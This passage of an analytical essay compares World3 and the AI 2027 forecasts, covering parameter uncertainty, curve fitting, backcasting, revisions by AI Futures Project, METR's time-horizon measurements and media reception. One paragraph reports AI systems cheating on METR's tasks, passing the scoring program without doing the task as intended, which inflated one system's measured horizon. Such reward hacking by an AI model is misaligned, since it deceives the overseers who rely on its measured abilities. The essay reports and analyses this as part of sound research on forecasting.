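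Forrester counted such guesses as data, and he told Oltmans that descriptive information was the most important input to a system dynamics model. In his view, people who work in a company or a government know a great deal about the pressures on them and how they respond, and they are mostly right about these separate parts. They go wrong when they try to work out in their heads what all the parts will do together, so he gave that step to the computer. Even something like morale could go into a model if the modeller chose a scale, tied it to real situations and used it consistently.

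A good argument for this approach is that a modeller who leaves out an influence because nobody has statistics on it implicitly assumes that its effect is zero, which is often the least plausible value.

System dynamicists also doubted the statistics that economists wanted. *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* (Sterman, 1983) discusses the t-test, which researchers use to decide whether an estimated effect is distinguishable from zero. The test assumes that the rest of the model is correct and that every variable is perfectly measured. A real effect can therefore fail the test because one of these assumptions is wrong, as experiments with artificial data have confirmed. The dispute went on for years, and *The Future of System Dynamics* (Sommer, 1982) describes "heavy counterblows" from system dynamicists, who argued that econometrics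 had worse flaws than their own method.

These are reasons to use judgement alongside statistics, but they don't justify omitting margins of error. Someone who knows an industry well can say that managers invest more when orders rise, but probably not whether they invest 5 or 15 percent more. Sterman was later stricter with his own field. In *All Models Are Wrong* (2002), quoted by Resilience, he calls it "sloppy and lazy" to ignore numerical data or to avoid statistical tools when they are appropriate.

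In *World Modelling from the Bottom Up*, Nordhaus (1975) proposed a remedy while reviewing a world model from the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina. The model's builders had assumed no technological change, as a pessimistic case. Nordhaus objected that nobody can call an assumption pessimistic without saying how likely it is. He wanted modellers to assign a joint probability distribution to the uncertain inputs and run it through the equations. The probability of any result is then the total probability of the input combinations that produce it.

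He doubted that anyone had the resources to do this for models with hundreds of parameters, and concluded that such models were too big to evaluate. Computing power has since grown enough for Heath and colleagues to run World3 a million times, though they used largely arbitrary ranges for many of the inputs.

### How the AI 2027 model produced its dates

The AI 2027 timelines model follows Nordhaus's procedure. Lifland and Jurkovic gave most inputs a range, and a Monte Carlo simulation turned these into a distribution of arrival dates for the superhuman coder.

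The ranges are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve. This suits delays, which can be very long but never less than zero. It also means, as titotal notes, that when several such delays follow one another, the median of the total is greater than the sum of the separate medians, so the simulation gives a later date than adding up the best guesses would.

For the first doubling of the time horizon, the median was 4.5 months, with an 80 percent interval from 2.5 to 9 months. Without any help from AI in the research, the 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten working years take this long:

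| Curve | First doubling takes 2.5 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes equally long | 41 months | 73 months | 147 months |
| Each doubling takes 10 percent less time | 21 months | 37 months | 74 months |

Sampling the doubling time captures the spread within each row, but not the difference between rows, which comes from the choice of equation. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for some of that uncertainty by dividing the runs between curves, but they could include only the curves they had thought of.

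Two inputs in the original version had no range. Every run started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's graph shows error bars. This omission matters little, because doubling the starting horizon removes only one doubling from the forecast.

The fixed 10 percent speed-up matters more. The median case in the second row takes 37 months if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, but 51 months if each takes 5 percent less and 28 months if each takes 15 percent less. Leaving out this range made the forecast look more certain than the modellers had reason to be. Lifland added a range for the speed-up in the May 2025 revision.

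The threshold for a superhuman coder did have a range, but each forecaster centred it on his own estimate, which was 1.5 months for Jurkovic and ten years for Lifland. Neither distribution therefore shows the full extent of their disagreement. Lifland defends the forecast on the grounds that it displayed both results prominently, next to a third from the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch's median was 2032, while the other two were 2027 and 2028. Readers who compared the three could see how much the results depended on who chose the inputs.

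### The RE-Bench curve that the program did not use

The modellers preferred a second, more complicated method. It first forecasts when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks in machine learning. They took that score to be the level of the best human. The time horizon then grows to about half a month, and the method adds delays for what the benchmarks don't cover, such as more complex engineering projects. Using the forecasters' central estimates, titotal calculates that the horizon stage takes about 18 months and the added delays another 24.5, before allowing for AI's help with research.

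To find the RE-Bench date, the write-up fits a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling:

> score = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

Here m is the date at which the curve is halfway up and k is its steepness. The time from that midpoint to a score of 1.5 is

> ln(1.5 ÷ (ceiling − 1.5)) ÷ k

With a ceiling of 2 and a given steepness k, this is 1.1 ÷ k. With a ceiling of 1.6 it is 2.7 ÷ k, and with a ceiling of 1.5 or less the score never gets that high. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of 2 and reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 gave similar dates, but all of these are above the score they were trying to predict.

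When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data as well, the curve had already almost levelled off. He did not believe this result either. He argued that data barely constrain a logistic curve's ceiling until the curve is clearly past its midpoint. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that it makes no sense to accept a ceiling of 0.5 when known solutions score 1.0. They were right to reject that fit, but they relied on knowledge of the tasks rather than the trend in the scores.

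In any case, the program did not use the curve. The code contains no function for the RE-Bench data, and each forecaster entered his own range for the date:

| Source of the date | 80 percent interval |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve in the write-up | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic's input | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Lifland's input | September 2025 to January 2031 |

At first, titotal claimed that the write-up omitted this input. He later found it in a table and apologised for calling the omission a falsehood, but still maintained that readers would assume the curve fed into the simulation.

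Lifland said that the curve had informed the ranges, which he and Jurkovic then adjusted for other considerations. He agreed that the write-up should have made this clear. He also thought it plausible that RE-Bench did not belong in the model, where it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's work on time horizons. AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding this and other mistakes.

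Adjusting a poor fit by judgement is reasonable, and Lifland's range was much wider than the curve's, so his adjustment made the forecast less precise. But a reader who thinks a date comes from benchmark scores will trust it differently from one who knows the forecaster chose it. Lifland accepts that the number of free parameters is a reason to distrust the forecasts. He tried not to tune the parameters to his existing views, but suspects he did to some extent. The model also changed forecasters' views, as Kokotajlo moved his own forecast to 2028 largely because of it.

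### Two curves through eleven points

METR had 11 measurements when titotal wrote his critique. He fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. One is the accelerating curve from AI 2027, without any speed-up from AI research, in which each doubling now takes 8.4 percent less time than the one before. In the other, the pace of doubling rises by a constant amount every year. With t in years from the start of the simulation in 2025, they are

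> first curve: horizon = 9.5 minutes × (1 − 0.217t)^(−7.9)
>
> second curve: horizon = 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²)

Calculating both for a few dates shows how well they agree about the past, and how badly about the future.

| Years from the start | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| −4 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
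| 2 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 | 800 working years | 5 working weeks |
| 4.6 | infinite | 4 working months |

Before 2025, the two curves differ by far too little for 11 noisy measurements to distinguish them. By 2030, one curve gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A statistical fit could put error ranges on either curve's parameters, but those ranges would not include the other curve.

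Lifland agreed that his choice of function was fairly arbitrary, but he finds titotal's alternative less plausible than his own if growth is superexponential. His argument is theoretical, and with so few measurements the choice has to rest mostly on theory. METR itself fitted only an ordinary exponential, whereas the full AI 2027 model has nine parameters in its simpler method and about 14 in the preferred one.

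To make the same point more broadly, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with the same data if they had a plausible reason to ignore some of it. He endorsed none of them and did not think they were equally likely.

| Assumption | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 percent less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
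| The faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continues steadily | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| The pace of doubling rises by a constant amount every year | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

Five of the six curves reach both thresholds by 2035, but they are not five independent pieces of evidence. As titotal says, most of the curves assume that present trends continue, that superhuman coding is possible, and that time horizons are a reasonable measure of progress towards it.

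### What a time horizon measures

The measurements are also limited, whichever curve is fitted to them. The people METR timed on its tasks were not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand. If experts doing familiar work needed only a third of the time, a one-hour horizon would shrink to 20 minutes. Applying this correction to every system would leave the doubling time unchanged, but it would change what a one-month horizon means, and so which threshold a forecaster should choose for a superhuman coder.

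The results also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's tasks mostly come with clear instructions and automatic tests, and much research work has neither. A benchmark of forecasting or graphic design tasks could show quite different horizons and a different trend.

Release dates can also distort the trend. Suppose a company releases two systems 24 months apart, the first seven months after finishing it and the second one month after. It finished them 30 months apart. If the horizon doubled five times between the two systems, each doubling appears to take 4.8 months when it took 6. Lifland and Jurkovic had cited shrinking release delays as a reason to expect acceleration, but withdrew the argument after titotal pointed out that shrinking delays suggest slower progress.

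Cheating has become a larger problem. A system cheats when it satisfies the program that scores a task without doing the task as intended. In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. Counting runs with cheating as successes rather than failures raises the horizon. Neither rule is obviously right, because a system that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it without cheating.

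11.3 and 270 hours are about 4.6 doublings apart. If the horizon doubles every four months, the choice of scoring rule alone moves the system a year and a half along the trend. The 270-hour figure would be hard to confirm, since a single task of that length takes a skilled person nearly seven working weeks, and a benchmark needs many of them.

Two years after the start, titotal's two curves differ by a factor of 3.4, while METR's highest and lowest figures for one system differ by a factor of at least 24. New measurements can distinguish the curves only if METR treats cheating the same way in all of them, and even then, which curve fits better may depend on the rule it chooses.

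## Checking the models against the past and later events

Backcasting means running a model backwards, or from an earlier start date, to see whether it reproduces the known past. Critics can try this as soon as a model is public. Checking a forecast against later events takes longer, and it only tests the forecast for years that have already passed.

### Running the models into the past

*Models of Doom*, by the Sussex group, claimed that starting World3 in 1850 instead of 1900 would shift the collapse by twenty years. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) rejects this criticism, following Ugo Bardi's argument that anyone who changes the start date must also recalibrate the parameters to the historical data.

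A small error is enough to produce such a shift. Suppose industrial capital really grew by 2.4 percent a year from 1850 to 1900, but the model has it growing by 3.4 percent. By 1900 the model has 63 percent too much capital, which puts it about 20 years ahead. Recalibration would correct this error, so Bardi has a point. But matching the historical record would then no longer test the model, because a modeller who can adjust hundreds of constants for each new start date can probably match any smooth history.

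The results of running the equations in reverse are even harder to interpret. Negative feedback loops shrink errors as the model runs forward, so running it backward enlarges them. Suppose that each year population closes 10 percent of the gap between its current size and a fixed level that the food supply can support. If population is 1 percent above that level in 1900, the reversed equation puts the 1850 population at nearly three times that level. If it is 1 percent below in 1900, the reversed equation gives a negative population for 1850. Equations that work well forward can therefore produce an absurd past population.

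titotal's backcast of the AI 2027 timelines model is easier to interpret because it concerns a single equation, the one for how much AI speeds up AI research. The model measures progress in "2024 months", the amount of progress that researchers made in a month of 2024. When titotal ran the equation back to 2022, it gave a pace of about 0.6. Jurkovic, one of the two forecasters, had estimated that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster than it would have been without them. By that estimate, research without the tools would have gone at 77 to 97 percent of the pace with them.

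The modellers tried to include Jurkovic's estimate by setting the speed-up at the start of the simulation to 1.1. But their equation multiplied the speed-up by a constant factor for each step towards the superhuman coder, so when the equation was run backwards, the speed-up fell below 1, as if AI had once slowed research down. The values they intended fit a different rule, in which only the part of the speed-up above 1 grows by a constant factor.

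| Position on the way to the superhuman coder | Speed-up in the original program | Speed-up under the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Half the distance before the start | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Start | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Halfway | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Superhuman coder | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The program averages these software research figures with a constant 1 for compute, so 0.40 becomes an overall pace of 0.70. titotal calculated that the original equation would need a final speed-up of just 1.17 to give a factor of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 at the start. Under the intended rule, the factor approaches 1 in the past and still reaches 8.5 in the future.

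The backcast revealed the same fault that had made the forecast too early. Correcting it moved the median forecast nine months later. Almost any final factor gives a sensible past under the new rule, so the correction does not show that the final factor of 8.5 is right.

### World3 against fifty years of data

Several researchers have compared World3 with what happened after 1972. Graham Turner did so in 2008 and Gaya Herrington in 2021, and Nebel and colleagues recalibrated the model in 2023. Guliyeva and colleagues summarise the results:

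| Study | Comparison | Closest run | What happens later in that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | Three runs against data for 1970 to 2000 | Standard run | Collapse as resources run out |
| Herrington | Four runs against data up to 2020 | Doubled resources, and comprehensive technology | Collapse from pollution in the first, a milder decline in the second |
| Nebel and colleagues | 35 parameters adjusted to eight sets of data | Between the standard run and doubled resources | Collapse as resources run out |

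In the comprehensive technology run, the cost of ever more technology eventually reduces industrial output, but there is no collapse. Herrington warned that the run's assumptions about technology might be too optimistic. The stabilised run, in which people also change their values and priorities, fitted her data worst.

Guliyeva and colleagues conclude that later work has largely overturned the early criticism of World3. The studies are evidence against the common belief that events had already refuted the model by 2000. They provide much less evidence about the collapse, because World3's runs follow nearly the same rising path for decades before they separate.

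A rough calculation from the standard run's 250-year supply of resources shows how late that separation comes. Extraction starts to take much more capital once about half of the original supply is gone. If use grows by 4 percent a year from 1970, the world reaches that point around 2014 with the standard supply and around 2030 with twice that supply. At 3 percent growth, the dates are about 2020 and 2041.

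On these figures, Turner's data ended at least a decade before depletion could distinguish the two runs. His close fit was evidence that growth had continued roughly as the team projected, but a critic who expected no collapse could also have predicted that growth. Herrington's data extend at best to the point where the runs separate, and only one of her two closest runs shows a collapse.

Nebel and colleagues chose World3's parameters to fit the data, so the good fit of their recalibration is not a successful prediction. The recalibration did still test whether the model ends in collapse, because the best-fitting parameters might have produced a future without one. But the result supports World3 only if the model's equations are right.

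Some data suggest that the equations need changing. Guliyeva and colleagues also describe a 2015 recalibration by Pasqualino and colleagues, who used data for 1995 to 2012 and compared the results with the doubled-resources run. Industry was less productive than in that run, services grew much more, and farmers produced more food with less damage to the land. The last two differences are the kind of adaptive response that critics said the team had left out.

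The most useful data since 2023 would be the share of the world's capital that goes into mines and wells. In the earlier example, industrial growth stops when this share reaches about 29 percent. A rapid rise from around 5 percent would support the standard run. If resource use kept growing for another decade or two without such a rise, the case for depletion would be much weaker. Population is a poor early indicator because in World3 it keeps rising for some time after industrial output starts to fall.

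### AGI forecasts and their inputs

Cotra's median of 2050 and Davidson's date of 2040 are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet, but their inputs are easier to check. According to AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson's original settings assumed. Using newer figures, without changing the equations, moves his model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

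The new figures make the original 2040 date look too late under the model's own assumptions. They do not confirm the model, because they measure how fast effective compute is growing, not whether 10³⁶ operations would be enough for AGI. A developer could reach 10³⁶ operations years early and find that the resulting system still cannot do some of the work.

AI Futures Project argues that forecasts based on compute have a surprisingly good record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Since 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted that human-level AI will arrive in 2029. Since 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has given it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028.

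Moravec's first date was wrong, and the other dates have not arrived. The record looks good mainly because many people now expect AGI around 2030, so the argument partly uses one set of forecasts to support another. These forecasters did expect rapid progress when few others did.

### Separating new data from remodelling

AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts often enough to show why they change. Its December 2025 model put the superhuman coder about five years later than the AI 2027 model had. This comparison uses Lifland's median inputs and an accelerating trend in both models, which gives January 2027 in the old model and December 2031 in the new one. With a steady trend in the old model, the difference is 3.25 years. The group divides the five years roughly as follows:

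| Reason for the later date | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates for the time-horizon trend and other inputs | 1 year | Partly new data: slower growth in horizons at 80 percent success accounts for 0.6 years |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years | Remodelling |
| Slower growth in compute and staff at the leading company | 1 year | New projection |
| Compute for experiments included | 1 year | Remodelling |

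Part of the two-year item came from an assumption that the modellers had not noticed. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled research productivity, software progress would stay twice as fast. Under Davidson's equation, the pace of progress would double at first and then slow as new ideas became harder to find.

The group also adjusts its forecasts outside the model. In April 2025 the program gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he put his own at 2030 because he suspected mistakes in the model. In December he moved the new model's median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for further mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median, although his intuition favoured an earlier date.

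In April 2026 both forecasters moved in the other direction, toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters had added results for three new AI systems and adopted a new version of METR's tests. Kokotajlo had also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his to 4.5.

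The shorter doubling time reflects METR's revised tests and a second look at older results, as well as new data. Kokotajlo also made a judgement based on how much the AI system Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, lowering the time horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one. This removes 1.6 doublings. At a steady four months per doubling, that saves a little over six months, about a third of the shift in his median, but it saves less time if the trend is accelerating.

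By August 2026 the group had two more ways to predict the automated coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

> time to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

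Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. With these values, the formula gives 21 months, or the spring of 2028. With a present uplift of 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, it gives 44 months, or the spring of 2030.

AI Futures Project found that the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave similar dates, and its overall forecasts became only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for more confidence, but it is a weaker reason than it appears because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but they concede they may have been biased, and Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

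Other changes to the August model had little to do with new evidence. The modellers added the time it takes to train a new system before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. They also stopped assuming that present progress is as fast as it would be without AI, because that assumption would have made their dates too early. Halstead, forecasting for the first time, thought his results were too confident, so he lowered the model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 percent.

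### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* makes predictions that readers can check month by month. An early review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that nearly everything predicted for August had happened by the end of September 2025, but noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

The AI Futures Project grades the scenario by pace. If something takes 12 months in the scenario and 16 in reality, the pace is 75 percent. In April 2026 the group used a pace of roughly 65 percent. In August it estimated 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. The two figures are not directly comparable because the August grading left out some older predictions about benchmarks and compute. The group calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75 percent.

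The scenario predicted the growing automation of coding well, and it also came close on the gap between American and Chinese systems, predicting about six months when it was about seven. It did badly on politics and security. As far as the group could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The group also thought American companies had not reached the level of security in the story, because they were not yet secure against their own AI agents. The largest error was in how important the public considered AI, although the group wondered whether it had chosen the right survey to measure this.

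These grades are weak evidence about the equations in the AI 2027 timelines model. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the team made the timelines and takeoff forecasts late in the project, when changing the dates in the story would have taken a lot of work. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of milestones, but otherwise the forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. The story can therefore turn out roughly right despite the error in the program's speed-up equation.

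The story also wasn't the team's median forecast. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but he had moved his median later by publication. So a pace below 100 percent does not by itself mean that progress was slower than the team expected.

### The surprise of November 2026

In August, AI was speeding up research much less than it did at that point in the story. In November, the group brought its forecasts forward sharply because of new evidence on the same measure. METR had spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3 and attributed about 80 percent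 of the acceleration to AI.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which would be five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. Less than three months earlier, the model's probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher, the system at the end of the model's second stage, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50 percent.

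Unlike the December 2025 revision, this one came mostly from new evidence, which also casts doubt on the earlier remodelling. The largest part of the five-year delay came from lowering the model's estimate of how much AI helps research before coding is fully automated, and METR's estimate suggests that this help had become much larger than in the new model. Correcting a real error can make a forecast less accurate if another error had been offsetting it.

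Lifland's adjustment for unknown mistakes has a similar problem, because unknown mistakes can make a forecast too late as well as too early. In December and again in August, he wrote that his 2030 median for the superhuman coder looked better than the old model's December 2028. But if an AI can replace every human researcher in 2027, full coding automation cannot come much later, and the old model's date would be closer than 2030.

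The group made new forecasts with several simple extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. It also kept the existing model and selected only the runs that matched METR's November estimate, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027. Selecting runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gave a later date, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in those runs than in most of the runs selected on METR's estimate alone.

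This selection is reasonable if the equations are right and only the parameters are wrong. But if fewer than 4 percent of runs match, 10,000 runs leave fewer than 400, all from a part of the model that its builders had considered unlikely. Lifland and colleagues think the equations may also need changing, and reached no firm conclusion about why the model failed.

Their evidence has weaknesses too. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, Infobae reports. METR's researchers also disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

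The main measurement was an index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so the index may exaggerate the improvement in research. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the true factor is near the lower limit of 1.3, the August model was not badly wrong.

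### The record of cautious forecasts

Some more cautious forecasters did no better. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Greenblatt was not always cautious, since he had called GATE's projections far too conservative.

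Their mistake was partly excusable, given the public evidence. thezvi grants that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Only Anthropic's unreleased models made that reading hard to maintain. People outside the companies can therefore reason well from the published data and still be wrong about the present.

A forecaster at Redwood Research identified a clearer mistake in his own forecast. He had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seems to be about 20 times as long. That is a difference of 2.3 doublings, or around nine months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. But on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons appear to be only half or a third as long as on METR's tasks, so it is still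 reasonable to doubt that benchmark results carry over to ordinary work.

Surveys of experts have been a poor alternative to models. In a 2023 survey that AI Futures Project cites, AI academics gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans in every task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Machines that do every task better than people could presumably also do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the question through, and neither date is a sound basis for expecting little change.

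Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives about a 6 percent chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027, the date Anthropic had predicted, so the forecast can soon be checked. The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. If powerful AI does not arrive in time, the 6 percent forecast scores 0.004 and a 50 percent forecast scores 0.25. If it does arrive, the scores are 0.88 and 0.25. A single result cannot show whether 6 percent was reasonable, because events with that probability sometimes happen.

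titotal's critique is easier to assess because it was mainly about equations and did not offer a competing date. His objections to the speed-up equation and the fixed 10 percent rule stand even if AI automates coding in 2027. By the same reasoning, finding those faults did not make a late date more likely than the remaining evidence would justify.

Checking economic forecasts will require the same care. If the world economy grows by about 3 percent in 2027, GATE's default projection of 23 percent will have been wrong. But 3 percent would fit both Acemoglu's forecast that AI will have a small effect over ten years and a forecast that AI will hardly affect growth until 2030 and then raise it sharply.

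## How simulations persuade the public and policymakers

Most people who formed an opinion about World3 or the AI 2027 forecasts did so from a short book, a story, or a newspaper's account of one, without ever seeing the equations. Their beliefs depended heavily on how these sources presented the results.

### The launch of *The Limits to Growth*

Forrester's book on World2, *World Dynamics*, reached few people outside the scientific journals in 1971. *The Limits to Growth* followed within a year with essentially the same structure and conclusions, and has sold 10 million copies, according to American Scientist. Hecox attributes the difference to the decision to write for general readers and to a very thorough publicity campaign.

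By the summer of 1971, well before publication, the Club of Rome was contacting decision-makers, including heads of state. Donella Meadows's draft circulated that autumn, and a copy reached Potomac Associates, a new research organisation, which acquired the rights to a version for the general public. Potomac hired an editor and an illustrator to rework the draft, and a public relations firm to prepare press releases. The Club planned translations into a dozen languages and wanted copies in the "right" hands.

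Newspapers across the United States covered *The Limits to Growth* on 27 February 1972, four days before the book went on sale. On 2 March the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars held a symposium at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. Xerox paid for it, and 250 invited guests attended along with the press.

Politicians at the symposium expressed cautious concern but endorsed only further study. Environmentalists welcomed the book as hard evidence for what they already believed, while economists dismissed it as another version of Malthus's warning that population would outgrow food. Hecox found that very few of these reactions came from a careful reading of the book. Most people could not study the model itself carefully, because the full equations came out more than two and a half years later. Only a few groups of critics, including the one at Sussex, saw drafts in time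 to reply.

*World Dynamics* and *The Limits to Growth* make a useful comparison because their models were so similar. American Scientist points out that Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* had prepared an audience for *The Limits to Growth*, but the same audience was there for *World Dynamics*. Forrester's book was also harder to read, so we can't tell how much of the difference in reception came from the publicity for *The Limits to Growth* and how much from its plainer writing. Either way, the quality of the model doesn't explain why only *The Limits to Growth* became famous.

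### Warnings from a computer

Hecox's references include some of the headlines. In July 1971 the *Denver Post* ran "Computer Warns of World Pollution Fight Errors". The following March, *Book World* reviewed the book under the title "A Computer Views our Future with Alarm". Both headlines attribute to a computer judgements that people made when they chose the equations and filled in the tables.

This probably made the warning more convincing. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on numerical advice they thought came from an algorithm than on advice they thought came from a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did. The experiments dealt with single estimates, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, so they are only indirect evidence about a simulation of the whole world.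 But they suggest that "a computer predicts collapse" and "seventeen researchers expect collapse" would have affected readers differently.

Forrester and the Meadows team often said that their graphs showed tendencies, not predictions. Another headline that Hecox lists, from *Chemical and Engineering News*, reads "World Model Forecasts Collapse". The magazine dropped the team's caveat, but the book had made that easy. The team wrote in the introduction that if present trends continue unchanged, the world will reach the limits to growth within a hundred years, and that the "most probable result" is a sudden and uncontrollable decline. None of the runs had a probability attached, so "most probable" was the team's judgement.

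The book also expresses varying confidence that growth will end within a century, so supporters and opponents could each quote the passage that suited them. In one place the team writes that growth will "certainly" stop within the next century, but near the end it only suspects that growth cannot continue for another hundred years.

The main claim is weaker than a plain prediction because it assumes that trends stay unchanged. But the team also called technological optimism the most common and most dangerous reaction to its findings, which left readers little reason to expect the trends to change unless governments adopted the team's own policies. The team also offered the runs as a guide to those policies. People can use a graph of collapse as a reason to stop growth only if they believe it shows, at least roughly, what would happen otherwise. Partly for this reason, American Scientist calls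 the model "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument".

The printed graphs were similarly ambiguous. They ran from 1900 to 2100, so readers saw seventy years of recognisable history continue without a break into the projection. Because the vertical scales had no numbers, readers could not check the curves against anything they knew.

### A story with appendices

*AI 2027* reached its audience mainly as a story. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that he and his colleagues chose a scenario because it feels more real than an abstract argument and people are more likely to finish it. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging, and Lifland thinks the rewriting contributed a lot to the scenario's success.

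The story came with five research appendices and the simulation code, and the website mentioned hundreds of reviewers. One of them was the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, though some reviewers had seen only parts of the text. titotal suspects that people treated the scenario as a serious project because it combined a compelling story with apparently rigorous research. The research was real, but the forecasts did little to set the dates in the story, although a reader who saw charts beside the text would naturally assume that they had.

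AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports that within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website and 166,000 had watched an interview with two of the authors on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Team members gave talks at Harvard and at OpenAI. Lifland says the response was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine Chinese treatments, from mainstream news to personal blogs and videos.

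A detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, as Lifland acknowledges. If a plot has ten developments and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the ones before, the whole plot has about a 35 percent chance of coming true. Some steps in *AI 2027* had much less than a 90 percent chance. Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the AI systems in the story develop.

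Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when it includes a cause for its outcome. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving a reason for it.

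*AI 2027* tried to counteract this by offering two endings, partly out of concern that a single one would seem too confident. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus still called it a "work of fiction", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story format attracted readers, but it also gave critics a quick reason to ignore the research.

### A curve that the model did not produce

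The project's most widely shared picture was a graph of METR's time horizons, with an accelerating curve drawn through them and extended into the future. It appeared in a side note explaining why the team expected a superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander later posted a version of it as "AI 2027's prediction". Kokotajlo wrote that the result for a newly released AI system was consistent with the curve, but that it was far too early to tell.

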